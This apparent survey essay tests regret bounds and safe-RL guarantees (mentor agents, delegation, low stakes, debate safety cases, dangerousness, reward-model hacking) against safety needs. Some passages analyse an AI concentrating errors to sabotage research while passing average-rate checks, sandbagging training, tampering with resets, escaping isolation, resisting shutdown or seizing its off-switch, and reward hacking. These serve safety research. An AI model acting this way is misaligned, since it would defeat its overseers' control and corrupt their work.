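The last step keeps the same algorithm and shows that its regret in an MDP is at most about $T$ times this total, or 316,000. It treats any difference between where the agent's action leads and where the mentor's would have led as a kind of catastrophe. If the total probability of such differences over the whole run is at most 0.32, then the probability that the agent's own choices have changed its situation is at most 0.32 in any given round, so its expected loss per round is at most about 0.32.

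A safe agent doesn't necessarily earn a high reward, since a robot that never leaves its charger is also safe. Inferring high reward from safety requires an algorithm whose risk stays low for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. An agent that never sees the payoffs can achieve this only by staying close to what the mentor would do.

The general regret bound is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, this is about 530,000 before constants. The published bound also contains the logarithm of $T$ and a measure of how hard the policy class is to learn. The logarithm alone raises the figure to about 7.4 million, which is more than the agent's maximum possible loss of one million. The bound becomes informative only after more than $10^{44}$ rounds.

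The algorithm's regret in the MDP is only sublinear, which by itself would permit rare disasters. But the same algorithm also satisfies the subconstant bound on the risk of catastrophe, which is the bound that matters for safety.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs the equivalent of a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and it has to observe the full state and know the policy class. They suggest giving the agent demonstrations at the start so that its questions don't have to cover the whole space of situations.

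### Delegating to a sane advisor

Plaut and colleagues' agent aims to match its mentor. In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can end up far better than its advisor. The advisor only has to be "sane". A sane advisor never takes an action that enters a trap and, in every state, has more than an $\epsilon$ probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. In a bandit, which has no traps, an advisor who chooses among ten levers uniformly at random is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 10%.

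The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses and gives them equal weight. Each one describes both how the environment works and what the advisor might do in each state. At regular intervals, the agent uses Thompson sampling to choose a hypothesis and a policy. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent leaves the decision to the advisor. After each round, it updates the weights and discards every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold $\eta$.

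As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent only takes actions that the advisor might also take, and a sane advisor never enters a trap. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, and the advisor's choice then helps to settle the disagreement, so it doesn't have to delegate often. Up to a constant, the expected number of delegations is at most $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$, however long the agent runs. With ten hypotheses, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, that is about 2,300.

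The danger is that misleading observations lead the agent to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the probability of this, averaged over the hypotheses, by $\eta(N-1)$, which is 9% in the example. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.0001 reduces the bound to 0.09% but allows 230,000 delegations. This limit on the chance of entering a trap is only a step in the proof, but it is more useful for safety than the regret bound.

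The theorem bounds Bayesian regret. Since each hypothesis has a prior weight of $1/N$, the bound for any single environment is $N$ times as large. With Kosoy's choice of $\eta$ it is

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac1\epsilon+A\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures how much mistakes that the agent can recover from cost, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Regret here is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means losing everything.

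For ten hypotheses and an effective horizon of a million rounds, $N^6$ is a million and $1-\gamma$ is one millionth, so the two cancel. In the most favourable case, with two actions, an advisor who is almost always right and no cost for recoverable mistakes, the remaining factors come to about 1.6, so the bound is uninformative even if $C$ is 1. It falls below 1 after about seven million rounds, but guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% would take about 700 trillion. The Bayesian bound is about 0.16 in the same case, so it is informative about the average over the ten hypotheses.

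That choice of $\eta$, about 0.016 in the example, is also risky because the agent may discard the truth with a probability of up to 15%. Kosoy chose $\eta$ to balance the terms of the regret bound, and a designer who cared mainly about traps would set $\eta$ much lower.

### An advisor who cannot stop the catastrophe

A sane advisor never loses long-term value, which is a very strong requirement when a catastrophe is already on its way. If someone else might release a dangerous AI in any round, each round of delay loses some long-term value, so a sane advisor would already have to be following the best plan for preventing the release. People may want an AI's help because they have no such plan.

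Kosoy has studied this case by dividing the states into safe ones, dangerous ones in which a catastrophe may happen at any time, and corrupt ones, which the agent must avoid. The advisor has to be fully sane only in safe states. In dangerous states, it is allowed to make fatal mistakes at a low rate, comparable to the rate at which the catastrophe happens.

In one example, someone must write down and confirm the right plan, a string of $n$ zeros and ones. Confirming a wrong plan is fatal, and catastrophe can also happen regardless in every round, with probability $1/n^5$ up to a constant. The advisor adds and erases digits at random, but nearly always recognises a wrong plan once it is complete. With $n=30$, the advisor alone would need on the order of a billion rounds to find the right plan, each with a catastrophe risk of about one in 24 million, so it would almost certainly fail.

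The agent starts with a fixed number of candidate plans, so it can write them down and leave confirmation to the advisor. As the problem gets harder, the agent's chance of failure, which is of order $n^{-1/4}$, goes to zero, while the advisor's approaches 1. But $n^{-1/4}$ is still 43% for $n=30$, and it reaches 1% only when $n$ is 100 million.

The result shows that an agent can be much safer than the advisor it learns from, if the advisor can recognise a good plan when shown one. That condition may fail for the plans where help would be most valuable. For example, an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't reliably judge a design for one.

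### Pessimism about anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that avoids novelty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. Suppose $L$ is 100 and the agent's current course gives 0.9 per round. If the agent believes a new scheme has a 99% chance of giving 1 and a 1% chance of giving $-100$, the scheme's expected value is about $-0.01$, so the agent stays on its course. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or below, and at random times so that the agent can learn from what mentors do.

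The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise, such as the first time anyone deletes a backup. The agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes such an event before a mentor has done so. The agent therefore doesn't need to identify which events are harmful. But the theorem doesn't protect against a harm that only a long program can recognise, or one that resembles something a mentor has already done.

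Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to small factors. They measure this regret from the agent's current position, so it leaves out the loss from any trap the agent is already in. Avoiding traps depends on the safety theorem. The bound applies to the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed a million after a million rounds. With $L=10$, one term of the bound is already 7.3 million by then, so the bound doesn't restrict the sum.

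The share of decisions that mentors make goes to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, near round one million, a mentor takes over about once for every 100 rounds the agent controls and stays in charge for about 230 rounds, so mentors still make about 70% of the decisions. By round one trillion, they make about 4%.

The theorems assume that the true environment has positive weight in the prior. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and that no computer can run exactly.

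### Safety on every round from a safe start

A designer may have no mentor but know that some actions are certainly safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2025) studies an agent that has to satisfy a safety constraint in every round without knowing exactly what it is. The agent knows a class of possible constraints that includes the true one, and it starts with a set of actions that are safe under all of them. After each action, it receives a noisy measurement of how close that action came to the limit.

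Suppose a robot arm carries a load of unknown weight, and a movement is safe if the weight in kilograms times the speed is at most 10. The designer knows that the load weighs between 2 and 10 kg, so any speed up to 1 is certainly safe. After some measurements, the agent has narrowed the weight to between 3.9 and 4.1 kg. Speeds up to about 2.44 are then safe for every weight in that range, and speeds up to about 2.56 are safe for at least one.

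The algorithm uses both limits. An ordinary learning algorithm recommends an action from the larger set, which includes every safe action and possibly some unsafe ones. A second procedure then replaces the recommendation with an action from the smaller set, in a way that loses little reward or gives the agent more information about the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo prove that with probability at least $1-3\delta$, every action the agent takes is safe and the regret bound holds. Regret is measured against the best single action that satisfies the constraint in every round. For linear constraints, the bound is of order $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the best earlier algorithm for this problem.

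This has the form of the safety guarantee defined at the start, with $\varepsilon=3\delta$. Reducing $\delta$ also raises the regret bound fairly little. One term of the bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$, which over a million rounds is about 3,000 for $\delta=0.01$ and 5,300 for $\delta=10^{-6}$.

Other theorems about constraints can look similar but limit only the total violation over the whole run. Sridharan and Yoo cite an early algorithm for which this total is of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 31,600 over a million rounds. They show that learning becomes much easier if only the total matters. In their version of that result, rounds in which the agent stays well within the limit can cancel out rounds in which it goes over. That may be acceptable for a monthly energy budget, but not for a limit the agent must never exceed.

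A safe agent may not learn anything useful. If measuring safe actions gives no information about the others, the agent has to stay in its initial set forever. Sridharan and Yoo define a measure of this difficulty and prove that if it remains large, no safe algorithm can bring average regret to zero. The guarantee also assumes that the constraint covers all the harm an action does. For example, each movement of the arm can satisfy the constraint while slowly wearing out a cable that eventually snaps.

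### Doing nothing when in doubt

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 but may do unlimited harm. The policy works well in a typical situation, and its average reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from that situation. If $L=1$, the policy's average reward is therefore at least $-5$ at a distance of 5, but it could be nearly $-1{,}000{,}000$ at a distance of a million.

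Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always follows the policy in the first round, as most bandit algorithms would, can have infinite expected regret. This happens when very unfamiliar situations are common enough for their average distance to be infinite. Their algorithm follows the policy only within a limited distance, and stops wherever the evidence shows harm. It has sublinear regret when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, although the bound gets worse exponentially with the number of dimensions.

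Caution can't help if every situation is far from the typical one. Suppose that, over a million rounds, every situation is at a distance of a million from the typical one. Following the policy once might lose 999,999, but abstaining throughout might forgo a million, and the agent can't safely find out which case it is in.

This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of catastrophe. Both the distance within which the agent is willing to act and the harm one mistake can do grow with the horizon. The guarantee also requires that doing nothing is safe. For example, a surgical robot can decline to start an operation, but it can't safely stop halfway through.

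### When the mentor makes a mistake

| Guarantee | What it limits | Who supplies the safety knowledge | What happens if the mentor errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, survival | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor | A mentor whose answers carry over to similar situations | The agent copies the mistake, and its regret need not rise |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward with traps | Reward lost compared with the mentor | The same | The same, even if the mistake leads into a trap |
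| Kosoy, delegation | Reward lost compared with the best policy, averaged over the hypotheses | A sane advisor and a list of hypotheses | The theorem no longer applies if the advisor can enter a trap |
| Kosoy, looming catastrophe | Reward lost compared with the best policy | An advisor who is sane once the danger has passed | The theorem allows rare fatal mistakes while the danger lasts, but none afterwards |
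| Ebtekar and Cohen | Simple events that no mentor has caused yet | One or more mentors | The agent may now cause the same event |
| Sridharan and Yoo | Chance of an unsafe action in any round | The designer, through a safe starting set and a class of constraints | No mentor, but if the starting set is wrong, the first action may be unsafe |
| Liaw and Plaut | Expected regret when losses have no limit | The designer, through a safe way to abstain and a policy that works in familiar situations | No mentor, but if abstaining is unsafe, the agent has no safe option |

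A mentor's errors can lead the agent to do more damage than the errors themselves would. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it, however small. Suppose an advisor has a one-in-a-billion chance of entering a trap, and all the hypotheses take this into account. The agent then has no reason to delegate that decision, and it may enter the trap itself because the hypothesis it is following wrongly recommends it. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can have several mentors, but it is only as cautious as the least careful of them, because an event counts as familiar once any of them has caused it.

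For Plaut and colleagues' agent, the total chance of catastrophe is the mentor's chance plus the regret. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake per round would cause a catastrophe in about 63% of runs of a million rounds, and so would an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

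## Which alignment claims survive these checks

Theorems that bound the chance of catastrophe assume a mentor or designer who already knows something about what is dangerous. In 2021, Christiano asked what would remain of the alignment problem if a small number of decisions could never do much harm.

### Low stakes and continual retraining

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". People then care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He argues that a good training objective is enough in such a situation. When the AI's inputs change, it may do badly for a while, but retraining lets it adapt before the losses add up to much.

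In the formal version, $U_t(y)$ is the total utility people can expect if the AI gives output $y$ in round $t$ and behaves like an aligned AI in every later round. The most that a single output can change $U_t$ is $\rho$, and $k$ is the number of rounds before the AI can learn from a decision. Christiano's goal is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt T)$ of an aligned AI's, which means that the shortfall is at most a constant times $\rho k\sqrt T$. For $k=1$, the argument runs as follows:

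1. Write $y_t$ for the AI's output in round $t$ and $y^*_t$ for the output an aligned AI would give. An AI that is aligned throughout achieves $U_1(y^*_1)$, and the real AI achieves $U_T(y_T)$.
2. In expectation, $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$, because both sides describe an AI that has just given the output $y_t$ and is aligned from the next round on.
3. The intermediate values therefore cancel in the sum
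$$U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$
4. Each term compares two outputs in the same round, so keeping the sum small is an ordinary online learning problem. If the losses are convex and the comparator is fixed, stochastic gradient descent has a regret bound of order $\rho\sqrt T$.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If the loss is convex, this process can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

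Only step 4 needs convexity. Christiano acknowledges that we can't easily prove the bound for neural networks, because their loss isn't convex. The comparator also changes, because the aligned AI has to be as capable as the real one, which keeps improving. He still expects a similar bound to hold. Gradient descent may fail to find the best model, but this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so he would accept low regret relative to the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment plan already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This argument is reasonable but isn't a proof, and he says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

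Christiano considers longer delays basically the same. For convex losses, $k$ copies of the learner can take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy handles $T/k$ rounds, and their regrets add up to about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. With $\rho=1$, a delay of 100 rounds and a million rounds overall, the total is 10,000, while Christiano's formula gives 100,000.

The argument doesn't show that $\rho$ is small. Suppose that one unit of utility is at stake per round for a million rounds. The bound $\rho k\sqrt T$ is then informative only if $\rho k$ is below 1,000, so with a delay of $k = 100$ rounds, each decision must do less harm than ten wasted rounds. In Kosoy's two environments, where the first action can lead to permanent ruin, $\rho$ is a million and the bound is a billion, far more than the million units at stake. The algebra is still correct there, and it counts the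 full cost of the trap, because $U_t$ includes everything that follows from a decision.

Low stakes is therefore an assumption about the world, and Christiano presents it as one. He notes that it requires AI systems to be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people. He also mentions that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, since some consequences appear only years later. He thinks a low-stakes world could still be harmful, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation could get worse in thousands of small steps, and only a good objective would prevent that.

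### A safety case that relies on low stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. During both training and deployment, two AI debaters argue over whether an answer or action is right, and a simulated human judge decides which one gets the reward.

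The judge will sometimes be wrong, so the objective isn't perfect. If the trained system still makes mistakes in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the regret bound becomes

$$O(\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon' T).$$

With $\rho=k=1$, an error rate of 1% and a million rounds, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. The second term grows in proportion to $T$, and more training on the same flawed objective doesn't remove it.

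Buhl and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that the company can tolerate the remaining errors. They assume the worst about each error and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions between resets, 1% of them are errors, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more between two resets is about one in five million. But an AI that wants to sabotage the research could concentrate its errors in a few periods. An average of ten errors per period allows 30 errors in up to a third of all periods, by Markov's inequality, so the average error rate alone can't rule out sabotage.

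The argument also depends on the resets and the isolation of the datacentre. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, which were connected to the internet by mistake, show that a developer can be wrong about isolation. Buhl and colleagues list interference with the resets as a possible failure. Their argument also needs a guarantee that the AI hasn't deliberately avoided some high-reward strategies during training, and they don't know how to get one. They conclude that current techniques don't support a strong version of the argument, and that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems in a carefully controlled setting could do useful alignment research before such systems exist.

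### Regret relative to the user's beliefs

Kosoy has proposed a regret bound as the main formal definition of alignment. In her proposal, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the AI asks the user questions in a formal language and explains each one in ordinary language. Under her "subjective regret bound", the AI is aligned if, as its planning horizon grows, it does as well as the policy that is best according to the user's own knowledge and values.

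The comparator is based on the user's beliefs, which may be false. This solves one problem with traps, because if the user knows which action is safe in the two-environment example, the AI can ask. If the user considers both equally likely to be safe, no policy has an expected reward above half the maximum, so an AI that picks either one has zero subjective regret and a 50% chance of ending in ruin. If the user is almost certain that the fatal action is safe, an AI with zero subjective regret takes it. The definition describes an AI that serves its user well given what the user believes, which is a sensible meaning of "aligned" but doesn't limit the chance of catastrophe.

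Real users also refuse to answer questions, contradict themselves and change their minds. To allow for this, Kosoy treats the user after each possible history as a separate player with separate beliefs and values, and measures regret against an equilibrium between these players. The AI then has a reason to help users learn more about what they want, and a reason to avoid changing what they want.

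Kosoy herself points out that if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately, the real user is outside the model class and the bound "guarantees nothing". The AI might then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to recognize that it shouldn't.

### Dangerousness

Kosoy's remedy is a second criterion that has to hold at the same time. It compares the learning AI with a baseline policy that is fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a person. Let $S$ be any event that the AI can observe. Write $\pi_{\text{base}\to S}$ for the policy that follows the baseline until $S$ happens and then switches to the best policy according to the user's beliefs. $\pi_{\text{learn}\to S}$ follows the learning AI until $S$ and then makes the same switch. The $S$-dangerousness of the AI is

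$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi_{\text{base}\to S})]-\mathbb{E}[U(\pi_{\text{learn}\to S})].$$

If this is zero or negative, then running the AI until $S$ is at least as good as not running it. The switch makes the criterion count damage to future opportunities. Suppose a machine can earn 1 per round for a million rounds, and the baseline earns only 0.5. The AI earns 0.6, but within the first 1,000 rounds it wears out an irreplaceable part, so from then on even the best policy earns at most 0.9. Without the switch, the AI seems better, earning 600,000 in total against the baseline's 500,000. With a switch to the best policy after 1,000 rounds, the baseline leads to a total of 999,500 and the AI to 899,700, so the AI's dangerousness is 99,800.

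Kosoy uses the example of a user who tries to shut the AI down. An AI with low dangerousness might resist for a short time without harming anything, but not for long, because that would lose too much reward. It would not do anything irreversible to the user, because that would permanently destroy value.

Dangerousness is still an expected value, so gains can make up for a risk of ruin. The criterion therefore limits catastrophe only as strictly as the user's utility function does. Suppose the AI earns 0.6 per round without wearing anything out, but halfway through the million rounds it takes a 10% risk of destroying the machine. If $S$ comes just after that, both policies have an expected total of 750,000, so the dangerousness is zero. If $S$ is any other fixed round, the dangerousness is negative. If the user's utility function gave the breakdown an additional penalty of ten million, the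 permitted risk would fall to about 0.5%.

Kosoy isn't sure that any useful AI can meet this criterion for every $S$. As a reason to think one could, she argues that an AI can test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions, without assuming anything about the user's beliefs. It could then depart from the baseline only when these tests show that an action is safe. This would take many tests. After 460 correct predictions in a row, the AI can be 99% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 1% of such questions. To be equally confident that its error rate is below one in a million, it needs about 4.6 million correct predictions in a row.

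Her main doubt is about debate. Some of the user's answers may be reliable only after the user has heard both sides. The AI can learn what the user says now, but it can't be certain in the worst case that no further rebuttal would change the user's mind. She writes that the dangerousness bound seems infeasible if the proposal needs debate.

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed the similar "Hippocratic principle" that, according to the user's beliefs, an AI should not be expected to make things worse than if the user had acted alone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains her algorithm with an AI that draws five plans for the next hour from its model of what the user would do. It carries out the plan it expects to leave the user most optimistic. If the user's own plans have a 1% chance of disaster, the chosen plan has at most a 5% chance, because it can be disastrous only if at least one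 of the five is. The AI takes control only when the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. This limits how much danger the AI can add in that hour, provided that it models the user accurately and the user judges risks well.

### Is every reasonable learner Bayesian in effect?

In his account of Kosoy's research, which includes her replies, Byrnes doubted that future AI systems would resemble the Bayesian agents in her theorems. Deep Q-learning, for instance, trains a neural network to estimate future rewards without explicitly weighing hypotheses. Kosoy answered that Bayesian regret measures how well an algorithm performs, regardless of how it works internally.

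She then made the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm "must have Bayesian regret vanishing in the limit" for some natural prior. She said this is true of deep learning algorithms too, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

Kosoy's claim is partly a definition, because she wouldn't call an algorithm reasonable if it failed the test. It also needs the word "natural", because without some restriction on the prior it would be trivial. For example, an agent that always pulls the first lever has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the first lever being best. For deep learning, Kosoy cites a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who proved that certain three-layer networks can learn any function that a similar network with smooth components can express. That result is about learning from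 a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to explore. Her claim about deep reinforcement learning is plausible but hasn't been proved yet.

If the claim is true, it implies little about safety. Without help, no agent can have vanishing Bayesian regret under a prior that includes both of Kosoy's environments. The natural prior for an algorithm that learns by trial and error must therefore leave out at least one of them. It can include traps the agent can recognise, but not every possible hidden trap. The claim doesn't establish whether the real world is among the remaining environments.

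Even if it is, we can't calculate the permitted loss there, because we know neither the Bayesian regret nor the environment's prior weight. The regret also concerns whatever reward the developers trained the agent on. An agent with vanishing regret becomes very good at earning that reward, which is bad if the reward is wrong. Kosoy's claim is useful to a theorist who wants one standard for many algorithms, but she didn't offer it as a safety guarantee.

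### The argument about the off-switch

Byrnes had a wider objection to using regret bounds for safety. He imagined someone asking whether an AI would seize control of its own off-switch, and being told that it wouldn't, because doing so would lower its score and violate the regret bound. He couldn't find a specific flaw in this argument, but it seemed too easy to him.

Kosoy compared regret bounds to security proofs in cryptography, which cover every possible attack within their assumptions without listing them. That is a fair description of such proofs, but a typical security proof shows that the chance of a successful attack is negligible, while a regret bound limits total loss. If seizing the off-switch causes a loss of 2,000 and the bound is 3,162, the AI can seize it without violating the bound. The answer that Byrnes imagined works only if the loss is larger than the bound, and even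 then a bound on expected loss allows the AI to seize the switch in a fraction of runs.

Byrnes also suspects that an AI has to pursue goals in its own thinking to invent new concepts. It would need to learn which thoughts are worth having, much as an agent learns which moves win a video game. This process could develop goals its designers didn't intend, and he expects attempts to prove low regret for it to fail until they address that problem directly. Kosoy agreed that an AI needs this kind of thinking and said she was trying to formalise it. In her framework, unintended goals appear as malign hypotheses in the prior. Both think the problem is real, but Byrnes expects the solution to require a very different kind of proof from those in the existing literature.

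Kosoy's theorems also cover only the AI's intended outputs, so they don't rule out an escape through a bug in the operating system. She has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

### From an accurate reward model to low regret

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Even if the reward model is accurate, the resulting policy may not have low regret on the true reward.

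A simple case with no states shows why a low average error on the training data doesn't ensure this, as Fluri and colleagues found in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error, and let $d$ be the share of the data that concerns the rarest action. The errors on any two actions then add up to at most $\varepsilon/d$. The agent picks a worse action only if the errors on that action and the best one together cover the true gap between them, so it loses at most $\varepsilon/d$ per round. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives:

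| Share of the data on the rarest action | Most the agent can lose per round if the average error is 0.001 | Average error needed to keep the loss below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.00001 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.00000001 |

With rare actions, the error has to be far lower than a developer could measure. For a language model, an action is a whole response, and the training data contain almost none of the possible responses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces rather than by its prediction error on the original data. The analysis covers networks that have to learn the features, whereas most earlier theory assumed that the reward is linear in known features.

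The problem gets worse with stronger optimisation. In Best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets the top score although it is worthless. Such responses add at most 0.001 to the average error, but the chance of picking one rises from about 1% with $N=10$ to about 10% with $N=100$ and 63% with $N=1{,}000$.

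Best-of-N picks any given response at most $N$ times as often as the language model writes it, so the average error on the chosen responses is at most $N\varepsilon$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more general bound on how much a reward model can overrate a policy, based on the policy's distance from the original model. This bound may be uninformative if training can move the policy arbitrarily far. It is also only an upper bound, and a distant policy may happen to avoid the responses the reward model gets wrong.

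The regret bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error. In its experiments, Best-of-N with a weak reward model could optimise too far, and a softer version that doesn't always pick the top-scoring response helped reduce this. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the best true reward any method can achieve depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on how often the original model already produces good responses. Best-of-N can reach this optimum only with a well-chosen $N$ and under a strict requirement on how often the original model produces good responses. A method that also estimates the reward model's uncertainty does better.

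### What accuracy leaves out

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts regret, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and two optimisation methods, Best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Accuracy and regret were related, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different regret. The relationship was generally stronger for Best-of-N.

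Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly but give all likely responses almost the same score, which leaves the language model little to learn from. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least like the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. In some cases, a very inaccurate reward model improves the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. When the scores vary too little, the policy has high regret because it barely changes, which is disappointing but need not be dangerous.

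A reward model that ranks outcomes correctly can still be dangerous when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and a catastrophe −1,000. A reward model that gives them 1, 0 and −1 ranks every pair correctly. But it scores a gamble with a 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of catastrophe at 0.2, which is higher than the certain neutral outcome. The gamble's true value is about −399.

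Average scores can also hide errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of learned and true rewards because comparing their averages misses errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most during optimisation.

### When a wrong reward does harm

A learned reward is "hackable" if it scores some policy higher than another that is better under the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues. The first says that if the set of policies is rich enough, as when the agent can vary its probabilities continuously, every non-trivial learned reward is either hackable or equivalent to the true one. The second says that with a finite set of policies, there is generally some learned reward that is neither. The paper finds that the first result carries over to agents that plan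 with an imperfect model of the world, but the second doesn't.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a reward is hackable doesn't tell us whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. A reward model that ranks a policy worth 0.59 above one worth 0.60 is hackable, for example, but the difference is too small to matter. So the fact that accuracy doesn't ensure low regret is a reason not to rely on the guarantee, but it isn't evidence that a particular system is dangerous.

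Some versions of the inference hold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a method that repeatedly asks people to compare the optimised policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and uses their answers to correct the reward. If the true reward is linear in known features and the comparisons are informative enough, total regret stays within a constant factor of an earlier algorithm's bound. Like Christiano's proposal, this method trains on the situations the policy creates. It also has the same limitation, because people can correct a bad policy only after it has produced behaviour to compare, which is acceptable in a simulator or a low-stakes setting.

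An AI that learns from people's actions instead of their comparisons can have low regret without learning how bad each mistake is. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches a person gradually learn which action is best. If there are no states and the person's regret is at most 3,162, the observer can keep its own regret to 3,163 by assuming that the person's latest action is the best one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the person's sublinear regret isn't enough for the observer to recover the reward function. Someone who avoids both a dull restaurant and a cliff edge shows only that something else is better, so an AI that learned from this person might not know which of the two mistakes is fatal.

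### The claims and the checks

In the table, each claim is read as a statement about safety, even where its author intended something else. Dangerousness has its own row because Kosoy added it to cover a case where her definition of alignment fails.

| Claim | Permitted loss | Irreversible mistakes | Bad runs | The actual environment | Outside the model class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
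| With low stakes, a good objective and retraining are enough (Christiano) | Order $\rho k\sqrt T$, or linear in $T$ if the objective is imperfect | Ruled out by assumption | Tolerable if $\rho k$ is small | Any sequence of inputs | No proof for neural networks | Survives if stakes are low and training achieves the bound |
| Alignment is low regret relative to the user's beliefs (Kosoy) | Vanishes per round in the limit, with no general rate | Allowed if the user doesn't foresee them | Averaged | Depends on what the user knows | No guarantee | Survives as a definition if the AI can model the user, but doesn't limit catastrophe |
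| A safe AI has low dangerousness (Kosoy) | Little or none relative to the baseline | Counted, as far as the user foresees them | Averaged, so gains can offset ruin | Depends on what the user knows | Meant to hold even if the AI can't model the user | Survives if an AI can meet the criterion and the user's utility function makes catastrophe costly enough |
| Every reasonable learner has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior (Kosoy) | Unknown rate | Some hidden traps must be left out | Averaged | Unknown prior weight | No guarantee | Fails as a safety claim, which Kosoy didn't make |
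| An accurate reward model gives low regret | Up to $\varepsilon/d$ per round in the simple case | Rare fatal actions may be missing from the data | Hidden by average error | Needs data on what the new policy does | No guarantee | Fails in general, but survives for regret if the error is small enough for the rarest relevant action |
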